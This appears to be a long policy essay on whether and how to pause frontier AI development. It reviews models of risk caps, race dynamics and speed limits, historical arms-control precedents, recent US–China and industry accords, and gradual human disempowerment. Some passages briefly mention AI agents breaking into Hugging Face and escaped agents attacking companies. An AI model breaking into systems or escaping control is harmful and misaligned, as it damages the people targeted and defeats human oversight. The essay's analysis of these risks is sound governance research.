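Governments are unlikely to accept an open-ended wait if they fear losing their lead. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on monthly risk and estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. Gan (2026) asks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* under what conditions a regulator could promise to keep the risk under such a cap without delaying development by more than a year.

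In Gan's model, a leading lab divides its growing compute among customers, capability research and safety research. The model starts with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work, a period that lasts 18 months at full speed. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, and each addition cuts the hazard of all later models by the same proportion.

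The cap is a total hazard of about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would carry a hazard 57 times as high, so safety research has to halve the hazard 5.8 times. At the productivity Gan assumes, each halving takes 2.9 months even if the lab devotes all its compute to safety, and the whole task takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, made up of 18 months at full speed plus a year of delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as Gan assumes, the lab cannot keep both promises.

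Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The lab spends a year on safety research alone, then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed, a year late. Its compute has quadrupled by then, so it needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and it uses the rest for safety research. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work if productivity is between 57 and 69 percent of the assumed level.

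At 69 percent, the plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers get nothing for 30 months but lose only 13 percent of the value of five years of services, because compute and model quality grow so quickly that most of that value arrives near the end. If the 18 months at full speed became 36, the loss would rise to 43 percent.

These figures follow from assumptions that Gan calls "judgments, not estimates". The 75 percent, the 18 months and the year of lead come from the AI Futures Project, which also guessed that careful development would cut the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats that cut as the result of a year's pause at the start, and calculates that a month of ordinary safety work would then have to remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard, or about 64 percent in a year. The earlier worked cases assumed 18 percent a year.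 Anyone who thinks 64 percent is too optimistic has no reason to trust the fall in risk from 75 percent to 8 percent.

The plan also depends on lessons from early models remaining useful for later ones. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as capability rises, the plan cannot deliver both promised results, even at the full assumed productivity.

Gan applies the same reasoning to a one-month pause, which is worthwhile if the safety knowledge gained reduces risk over the rest of the path by more than the current model adds during the pause. Gan credits this condition to Damon Binder's 2021 work and to Bostrom. In the scenario, a month's pause at the very start lowers the chance of catastrophe by about three percentage points. A pause that begins after month 15.9 raises the chance, because by then the existing model is itself dangerous and little of the path remains for the new knowledge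 to make safer.

A later pause can still be better than an early one if stronger models make safety research more productive. If productivity triples over the 18 months and half of early knowledge fades, the best time to start a year-long pause is month 9.2. Starting then leaves a 27 percent risk, a small improvement on the 30 percent from starting at once. Neither pause would meet Gan's cap, because the hazard would exceed it once development resumed.

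### Keeping the option to stop

In all these models, waiting is worthwhile because safety work makes the launch less dangerous. Waiting can also be worthwhile when nobody can make the launch safer, if people learn in the meantime whether it is dangerous. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it is largest when one of the choices cannot be undone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a technology has a 60 percent chance of bringing a benefit of 100 and a 40 percent chance of doing permanent harm of 120. Adopting it now is worth 60 − 48 = 12 on average. Suppose also that waiting a year shrinks either outcome by 5 percent. If people learn during that year whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, they can adopt it only if it is beneficial, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 95 = 57 on average. If they learn nothing, adopting it after a year is worth only 11.4,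 and they should have adopted it at once.

The case for waiting is less clear when people also learn by building. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models learning both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. Scaling up reveals the technology's effects but cannot be reversed, while waiting reveals some of those effects safely but delays the benefits. The company that controls the technology is keener to scale it up than is best for society, because it receives a larger share of the gains or bears less of the harm. The company may also know more than the regulator, who is unsure exactly what it wants or how it learns.

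They recommend an adaptive speed limit. The regulator caps how far the company may scale up in each period and adjusts the cap as public evidence comes in. It sets the cap at the level it would choose if it ran the company with only its own information. The company may go more slowly. Because the company is keener than society to scale up, any private evidence that makes it hold back would give society an even stronger reason to do so. The company's private knowledge can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan.

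Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across all the ways the company might learn and all the preferences of this kind it might have. If there are finitely many levels of technology, this rule is also the only one with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace later. This is a practical advantage, because companies that expect a rule to be dropped may act to influence what replaces it. The result still holds if waiting also gives people time to reduce the harm, even when harm is harder to reduce at larger scale.

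The proof does not show where the limit should be, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that to democratic debate. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology, which is hard when experts cannot agree on a measure of AI capability, and to stop the company from exceeding the limit. The model has only one company, so it leaves out rivals that the regulator cannot control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 call for a pause was premature, because stronger models had since done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them. They wrote this in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. That incident fits their case for learning by doing, because researchers learned a lot from it and it did little harm.

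### If waiting teaches nothing

If instead safety work achieves nothing and no useful evidence arrives, *k* is zero and the stopping level is 100 percent. Under the simple rule, people should then launch at once at any risk short of certain disaster, because the rule gives no value to a world without superintelligence. If that world has some value, the choice is between launching now and never launching, and Jones's limits apply. With γ at 2, people should refuse a risk above 4.9 percent if AI would bring only faster growth, and above 29 percent if it would also halve the death rate.

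Bostrom's impersonal argument for patience also fails in this case, because a delay that doesn't reduce risk only wastes resources and exposes humanity to other dangers. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, slowing down increases total state risk, and it leaves step risk unchanged if the danger is proportional to speed. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit becomes a fixed cap on the level of technology, because a company that has learned all it can at one level gains nothing by waiting to move up.

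In Gan's scenario, limits on compute that stretch development from 18 months to 30 would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research did nothing. Making companies use older models for AI research would raise it by 16.8 points, because the rule slows them most near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A year's pause at the start would still lower it by 4.7 points, because the lab's compute would keep growing during the pause and the lab would then pass through the dangerous levels faster. The estimate for the pause assumes that the risk at each step only doubles when speed doubles. If the risk rises more sharply, the pause could raise the chance of catastrophe instead, which is the usual worry about an overhang.

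Nobody has yet measured how much hazard a month of safety research removes, so a planner would have to act without knowing *k*. Delaying launch for a trial year of research could help the planner estimate it. Suppose the risk is 50 percent, *m* is 0.025, and *k* is either 0.2 or zero. If *k* is zero, the planner launches after the trial year and has lost about 1.2 percentage points of the chance of a good future. If *k* is 0.2, the planner waits the full 7.5 years and gains almost 24 points. The trial year is worthwhile if there is at least a 5 percent chance that *k* is 0.2, provided that a year is long enough to tell.

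## Whether AI development would continue regardless

All the calculations about delay assume that somebody can decide to wait. Amodei doubted this in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from early 2026. He wrote that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that the technology almost appears by itself once there is enough data and computing power. In his view, other companies would soon replace any that stopped, and authoritarian states would carry on even if every democracy stopped, because nobody could force them to stop. Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was in effect committing himself to the race.

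Amodei argues that technology advances whatever anyone decides, that no single company or state can stop it, and that no agreement between companies or states could hold. These three claims need different evidence. Showing that Anthropic can't stop AI by shutting down, for example, doesn't show whether the American and Chinese governments could stop it together.

Frontier AI needs huge data centres, which people have to pay for and allow, so the claim that technology advances whatever anyone decides is, taken literally, false. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure, and that supporters of both parties in communities across America have opposed the data centres. Karpf argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable,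 because new technologies develop in whatever direction is profitable and regulation changes which uses are profitable.

A weaker version of the argument is harder to dismiss. As long as AI is profitable and useful in war, somebody will want to build it, and cheaper methods will let more people try. But this is a prediction about people's choices, which can change. By September, Amodei himself was urging the industry to slow down.

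The claim that no single company or state can stop AI is easier to defend. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would continue, and the AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up about a year after an American halt. Whether an agreement could hold is a separate question that depends largely on what each side would gain by breaking it.

### A race that nobody can leave

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI then works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where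 *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

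*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*),

or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two bitter enemies and µ = 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5. They end up with a 50 percent chance of disaster, although both would be better off if both took full precautions.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader can work out exactly how much safety it can choose without losing its lead. It sets *s* at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a team that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ = 1.

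| Teams | Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | Enmity 1, capabilities known to all | Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | Enmity 0.5, capabilities known to all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |

More rivals make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge of each other's progress. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. With enmity between teams (*e*) at 0.5 and the relative importance of capability (µ) at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

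The finding about knowledge counts against companies publishing how capable their models are, as OpenAI and Anthropic have recently done, because rivals who learn that they are closely matched may hurry. But nobody can police an agreement without that information, and Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust an agreement needs. Publishing capabilities is therefore most dangerous when there is no agreement.

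In this model, every team builds AI and chooses only how carefully to do it. The model shows how bad a race could get, but not whether the teams would agree to stop.

### When self-interest favours stopping

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two rival states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. If a state that races wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe for both, but there is no such risk if a state that pauses wins. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* in a catastrophe, so *W* is the winner's advantage and *C* is the harm from losing control.

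The table shows one state's payoffs when the two states are equally capable and the winner takes everything (*W* = 1). If both race or both pause, each wins half the time, but a state that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. For example, at *C* = 3 a state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or 0.33.

| Cost of losing control | Both pause | It races alone | It pauses alone | Both race |
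|---|---|---|---|---|
| *C* = 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| *C* = 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.19 | −0.03 |
| *C* = 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

At *C* = 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 0.57 rather than 0.50 if the rival pauses, and 0.28 rather than 0.06 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 0.28, though each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what people usually have in mind when they say an agreement could not hold.

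At *C* = 3, a state should pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. Both pausing and both racing are therefore stable, and which one happens depends on what each state expects the other to do. At *C* = 10, a state should pause even if its rival races.

For equal rivals, the game changes at *C* = 1.6 and again at 8.9. These values determine how much risk of catastrophe a state would accept to try for its own safe victory rather than settle for a rival's, which is worth 0. The state would accept a risk of up to 38 percent if *C* were 1.6, but only up to 10 percent if *C* were 8.9. A government that believed the 15 percent figure would therefore be stuck in the prisoner's dilemma only if it were rather reckless.

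A clear lead can make a pause less stable. Suppose the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both states paused or both raced, and *C* is 3. The leader should pause whatever its rival does, but the rival should race, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 percent to 38 percent. By the paper's formulas, the rival would join the pause only if *C* were above 3.6. If the loser still got 30 percent of the value of winning, that threshold would fall to 2.2 and both states would pause. A leader that wants its rival to pause therefore has a selfish reason to promise it a share of the benefits.

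Inspections could also make it less worthwhile to cheat on a pause. In the table, racing alone multiplies a state's odds of winning by about 4.5. If inspectors exposed a cheat early enough to cut that multiplier to 2.1, racing alone at *C* = 1 would be worth 0.48, less than the 0.50 from pausing together. A joint pause would then be stable even for a state that did not greatly fear losing control. The chip tracking in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is meant to have this kind of effect.

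The model overstates the benefits of pausing. In the model, a pause removes all danger and one of the states still ends up with a safe superintelligence, but a real pause might reduce the risk only slightly. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker that chooses once, whereas governments face elections and lobbying and can change course every few years.

Roussel and colleagues, two of whom belong to the Future of Life Institute, accept that competition still dominates but argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. They cite opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order that developers share safety test results, and the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at a summit in Britain that year. This evidence is getting old, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

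### What people have stopped before

History contains several cases of lasting restraint, though each covers less than a halt to AI would. These cases contradict the claim that technology always advances and agreements never hold.

| Technology | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Certain experiments that joined genes from different organisms | About seven months, from July 1974 to February 1975 | Other genetic research |
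| Human cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned baby, so far as anyone has confirmed | Nearly 30 years since scientists announced Dolly the sheep in 1997 | Animal cloning and some research on cloned embryos |
| Biological weapons | The American offensive programme | 57 years, since 1969 | A secret Soviet programme, until about 1992 |
| Medium-range nuclear missiles | All such American and Soviet missiles launched from land | 31 years, from 1988 to 2019 | Every other kind of nuclear weapon |

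The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA expected to start again soon, and there was hardly any industry to lose money. After their meeting at Asilomar, they resumed most of the work under containment rules. Their example shows that scientists can pause their own research for a few months, but halting a trillion-dollar industry for ten years would be much harder.

Dozens of countries have banned human cloning, and that restraint has lasted far longer. But a cloned child gives no country an advantage, so governments had little reason to cheat. Individuals can still break such rules. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and other scientists did not quickly follow his example.

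Biological weapons are the most worrying case. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons took effect in 1975 with no system of inspection. The Soviet Union helped to write the treaty and signed it, but secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths Soviet officials blamed on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992, 17 years after the treaty took effect.

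Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme who moved to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon. This counts against Lifland's hope that an American pause would convince China that the United States was serious, unless China could verify the pause. But the United States kept up its restraint despite the cheating. It could do without biological weapons because it still had nuclear weapons, and it is not obvious what a country that gave up superintelligence could rely on instead.

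An early attempt to control nuclear weapons failed, but later ones did better. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today only nine do. Under a treaty signed in 1987, the superpowers destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and inspected each other's sites. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it.

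The missile treaty limited something that both sides already had in large numbers, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much. An agreement on superintelligence would be more like the failed proposal of 1946, because it would have to stop something that nobody has yet and that might be decisive for whoever got it first. Its prospects also depend on what it covers. Inspectors can find a large cluster of chips, as they could find a missile base, but a state can hide research into better training methods, much as it can hide work on biological weapons in ordinary laboratories.

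### The American and Chinese positions

Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at a summit in Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. According to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), they agreed to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next round due by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said beforehand that the two sides were discussing out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups.

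A hotline would help if, for example, escaped agents attacked a Chinese company and the Chinese government had to decide whether the United States had sent them. It does not limit what either country builds. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out that the White House announced the hotline without saying who would run it or which incidents it would be used for.

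Trump ruled out a slowdown. He answered Amodei's September essay by saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Trump as saying that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share technology because America was at least a year ahead. ChinaTalk estimated the lead at six to seven months. Trump treats the lead as a reason to keep going, whereas in the race model it is a reason for the leader to pause, because it would probably win anyway. He may think the danger is small, or that most of the benefit comes from being far ahead.

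Xi said at the White House that the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control. He gave up nothing by saying so, so the statement is weak evidence of what he would concede. China's Global Times, as Alberto quotes it, accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly on advanced AI and to exclude China from governing the technology. An agreement that gave China an equal part in writing and enforcing the rules would answer the complaint about exclusion, unlike Amodei's proposal to slow down while tightening controls on chip exports.

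Other countries have gone further than the United States and China, the two that matter most. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* that six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but they set no deadlines and no common limit on risk.

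### What companies may agree among themselves

On 29 September, four days after the summit, Trump signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Under the accord, companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team test those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

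The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and, as Rugaber and colleagues report, talked of naming about ten people to oversee it. The signatories left open turning it into law later. It does not require anyone to slow down, but outside auditors could make a later slowdown easier to verify.

Private agreements to slow down face a legal obstacle. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued them on 18 September under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to limit competition. The subscribers, who want to represent all paying customers in the country, say that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed with Amodei's essay on the day he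 published it. They also cite the July letter, in which employees wrote of intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow" development.

The plaintiffs do not object if a company decides by itself to slow down, but a company that does so may lose its place to a rival. If the plaintiffs are right, the law allows companies to slow down alone, which is likely to fail according to race models, but forbids them from agreeing to slow down together, which might work. Their suit could also threaten schemes like the one in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Under that scheme, a developer whose model failed a set of safety tests would pause and notify its rivals, who would also pause until they had adequate precautions.

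Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that he asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, and that Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work. The suit may fail, because public statements of agreement fall short of a deal. Even if it succeeds, antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors and would not prevent Congress from requiring every company to slow down.

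### AI 2040 and the effect of acting alone

*AI 2040*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is the most detailed recent plan for a joint slowdown. In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction, but considers the plan plausible enough to aim for.

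Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint regulatory system with China the plan's linchpin. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a "verified slowdown" in which companies in several countries advance slowly towards superintelligence. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Axios that development would then take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year. People would use the time to solve alignment, adapt their laws and spread AI's power more widely.

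In Rodriguez and Cox's account, the two countries ban runaway intelligence explosions, but economic growth still roughly doubles every year. This makes the plan closer to pacing than to a halt, although Semafor calls it a temporary pause. It also gives both governments more reason to accept the plan, and means that increasingly capable systems would be in use throughout the decade.

A scenario can show that the steps of a plan fit together, but not that governments would take them. Governments would also have little time to negotiate. American and Soviet negotiators began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981 and had a treaty six years later. If talks starting today took as long, the treaty would come after 2030, the year superintelligence would otherwise have been built in the scenario.

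Anthropic's postponement of a training run shows how little one company gains by doing less than stopping. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Most of the delay disappears because the company's other research continues. Waiting before using each new model for AI research does more:

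| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every improvement, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate of two to three days covers only one postponed training run, not a halt to all of Anthropic's research or all of America's. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

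### "If we do not build it, someone worse will"

People who expect others to keep building AI often conclude that they may as well build it themselves. Amodei makes a version of this argument when he writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of the benefits altogether or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". The argument can be sound, but it depends on several facts that the people making it seldom establish.

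Suppose a careful company's AI would cause a catastrophe with probability *r*, and a careless rival's with a higher probability *R*. If the careful company competes, it finishes first with probability *a*. If it stays out, the rival builds the AI anyway with probability *b*, and otherwise nobody does. Leaving aside the benefits of AI, competing reduces the danger only if

*ar* + (1 − *a*)*R* < *bR*.

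Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 10 percent if a careful company builds the AI first and 30 percent if its rival does, and let *b* be the probability that the rival would build it if the careful company stayed out. If the careful company is certain to finish first, it should compete when *b* is above one third. If it has only an even chance of finishing first, *b* must be above two thirds. If its presence also makes both companies cut corners, raising their risks to 15 and 45 percent, the overall risk with an even chance is 30 percent. This is the same as if the rival were certain to build the AI alone, so competing would not be safer at any value of *b*.

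The formula also leaves out timing. If a rival would take three years longer without competition, there would be three more years for safety work. Careful companies can unintentionally shorten that time, because rivals learn from their models.

A "worse" rival might be more careless, or it might be an authoritarian government that would use an obedient AI to oppress people. The second danger arises only if the AI would obey its owners. If nobody can yet control a superintelligence, it matters much less whether Americans or Chinese build it, because neither could control it. Someone who fears authoritarian power most therefore has to believe that the rival could learn to control its AI.

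The argument can also be self-fulfilling. If two developers each build because they expect the other to, both expectations turn out correct, yet either might have stopped if it had trusted the other. This is the bad stable outcome at *C* = 3 in the payoff table. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race as well. A Chinese developer could also say that it must build AI before someone worse does, meaning the Americans. Developers in both countries could sincerely believe that they were the more careful ones, but at least one side would be wrong.

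Even when the facts support the argument, some philosophers doubt that it settles what a person should do. Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Judged only by the consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning ignored people's special responsibility for what they do themselves. George might still be right to accept, particularly if he worked slowly and lives depended on it, but he could not use the same excuse if he worked faster than anyone else in the laboratory.

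Scientists on the Manhattan Project had a better case than most for the excuse that someone else would build it anyway, because they feared that Nazi Germany would build the atomic bomb first. By the end of 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious prospect of building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat then left the project because his reason for joining was gone, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Developers who make this argument should therefore say what evidence about their rival would make them stop, and somebody should keep looking for that evidence.

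Whether AI development would continue regardless depends on what rivals would do if one developer or country stopped. Their speed while everyone is racing is weak evidence of this. A government could learn more by publicly offering to stop if its rival also stopped and admitted inspectors. If the rival refused reasonable terms, the case for continuing would be stronger. Anthropic has pledged to slow down if all its competitors do, but it cannot inspect them or bind their governments. The United States or China could offer the other a halt with inspections, but neither has done so.

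## Whether people could be displaced gradually without choosing it

Developers who race to superintelligence know that they are building it, but people might also lose control of their future through millions of smaller decisions about other things, such as how to make hammers more cheaply. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen even if no AI system ever tried to seize power.

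People can depend on AI without being disempowered by it, just as they depend on electricity grids. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment, which even a large and rich population could meet. People must lose the practical ability to set important goals, challenge decisions and change how AI operates, and they must have no realistic way of ever getting it back.

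### How the argument runs

The argument has four steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work, taxes, military service and attention.
2. AI could come to supply most of this better or more cheaply than people can.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them, and votes and purchases lose force as well.
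4. Losses in one area speed up losses in the others, until people cannot reverse them.

The first step includes pressures that nobody designed. A government that depends on taxes gains from educating children, and a ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. Culture is under similar pressure, because a society whose beliefs stopped its members from working or raising children would not last long. A society that relied on AI could hold such beliefs and still prosper economically.

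The fourth step could make a series of setbacks hard to escape. Whoever has economic power can pay for lobbying and media, which change what people believe and vote for, and new laws can then speed up automation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people's share of influence shrinks although they may live better than before, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer secure even their basic needs.

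In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit writes that civilisation serves people mostly because they are useful, though it is hard to establish that this is most of the reason. Rich countries support millions of pensioners who will never work again, which suggests that law and custom can protect people who are no longer useful. But pensioners vote, and they have working relatives who expect to retire. No country has tried to provide this kind of support when almost nobody worked.

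### From a hammer factory to the tax office

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* describes a hypothetical hammer company that can replace its workers with faster robots and its managers with AI agents. Suppose, with invented figures, that the company pays 100 people $50,000 a year each and the government takes 30 percent of that, or $1.5 million a year. The owner replaces 90 of the workers with machines that cost $1 million a year, which saves $3.5 million a year. The dismissed workers can look for jobs at other hammer companies.

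The company then cuts its prices, and its rivals must automate or close. Competition passes most of the savings on to customers, so an owner who regretted the change could not rehire the workers without going bankrupt.

As this spreads through the economy, the tax authority collects less from wages and more from companies whose accounts are too complicated for human inspectors. The authority buys an AI system that finds more unpaid tax with fewer staff. Later, ministers ask the same system which tax reforms would work and choose from the list it produces.

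*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) describes three ways people lose control of decisions. People leave the process, AI systems gain a deciding role in it, and AI systems shape the options that reach the people who remain. All three appear in the tax office. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls the third the most subtle, because people would not know about the options they never saw.

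| Stage | What workers can still influence | What voters can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| One company automates | They can move to a rival or strike there | They can change labour and tax law, with officials who understand the industry |
| Its rivals follow | They can bargain only in jobs that still need people | They can tax the machines and support the unemployed, though companies may threaten to leave |
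| The tax authority relies on AI | Strikes hardly affect production or public revenue | They can elect a new government, but it needs the same systems to find out what it can do |

If taxes on wages supply 70 percent of public revenue, a strike by half the workforce would cost the government 35 percent of its income. Once that share falls to 10 percent, the same strike would cost it 5 percent. Workers would still have the right to strike, but the government would have much less reason to give in.

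Nobody in this story makes a foolish decision, and voters keep the right to vote throughout. The story is weakest at its last stage, because a sensible government could keep enough inspectors to run the office without AI, or get a second opinion from a competing system. But keeping the inspectors would mean paying for skills the office seldom used, and governments find such spending easy to cut.

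### The comparison with oil states

Some governments already live on income that depends little on their citizens' work. Political scientists call these rentier states, and many of them treat their people badly. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, argues that a government living on taxes from AI capital would also lose its reason to look after its citizens. It concludes that such a tax should become law while governments still have that reason.

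The paper overstates its case when it says that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Saudi Arabia and Oman are fairly rich. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource incomes per person, and each had a single autocrat for decades. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, when the rate in Equatorial Guinea was still 109. Eibl and Hertog found that rulers spend oil money on their people when revolt is a serious threat.

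Their finding shows that oil income alone does not determine how a government treats people. It is less reassuring about AI, because every oil state still needs human soldiers and police, which gives its rulers some reason to fear the public. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could remove that reason.

Norway is the usual example of a country that escaped the problem. It was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series, doubted that this success proves much about institutions, because Norway differs from a country like Congo in too many other ways. AI profits may be harder to hoard than oil profits, because an AI company has to keep spending to stay ahead of cheaper models, while an oil field keeps much of its value even if its owner does nothing. But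 AI does not run out as oil does, so rulers would lack one reason to develop their people's skills.

### Whether ownership and law would keep people in charge

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their wages and still be wealthy, because they own the companies and the machines. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do, governments can tax those wages at more than 50 percent and give the money to people. As rich consumers, people would also still decide which films, news and ideas succeed.

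This is a strong objection to the claim that everyone would lose power, but it applies much less to people who own little. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calculates that if AI performs every essential task, capital's share of income approaches 100 percent and the distribution of capital alone determines who is rich. The paper finds that sharing out capital and paying a basic income from a capital tax can produce the same after-tax incomes. But a basic income leaves the capital with its present owners and has to rise with total capital income, so recipients depend on the government to keep paying. If they owned capital themselves, the government would have to take it from them to cut off the income it provides.

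The paper also weakens the case for the tax on AI services that *Position* favours. It predicts that AI services will make up a vanishing share of output in the long run, because hardware or human help will become the scarce input, and the tax would then raise almost nothing. A tax on capital would keep raising revenue for longer.

Defenders of the argument reply that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can still work, but in an automated economy they could not. Owners can also keep legal title to something while losing control of it. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, yet the king has no say in what it collects or how the government spends the money. This example partly counts against the defenders, because English kings noticed they were losing power and resisted. Charles I was executed and James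 II was deposed. Owners who saw their control slipping might resist too.

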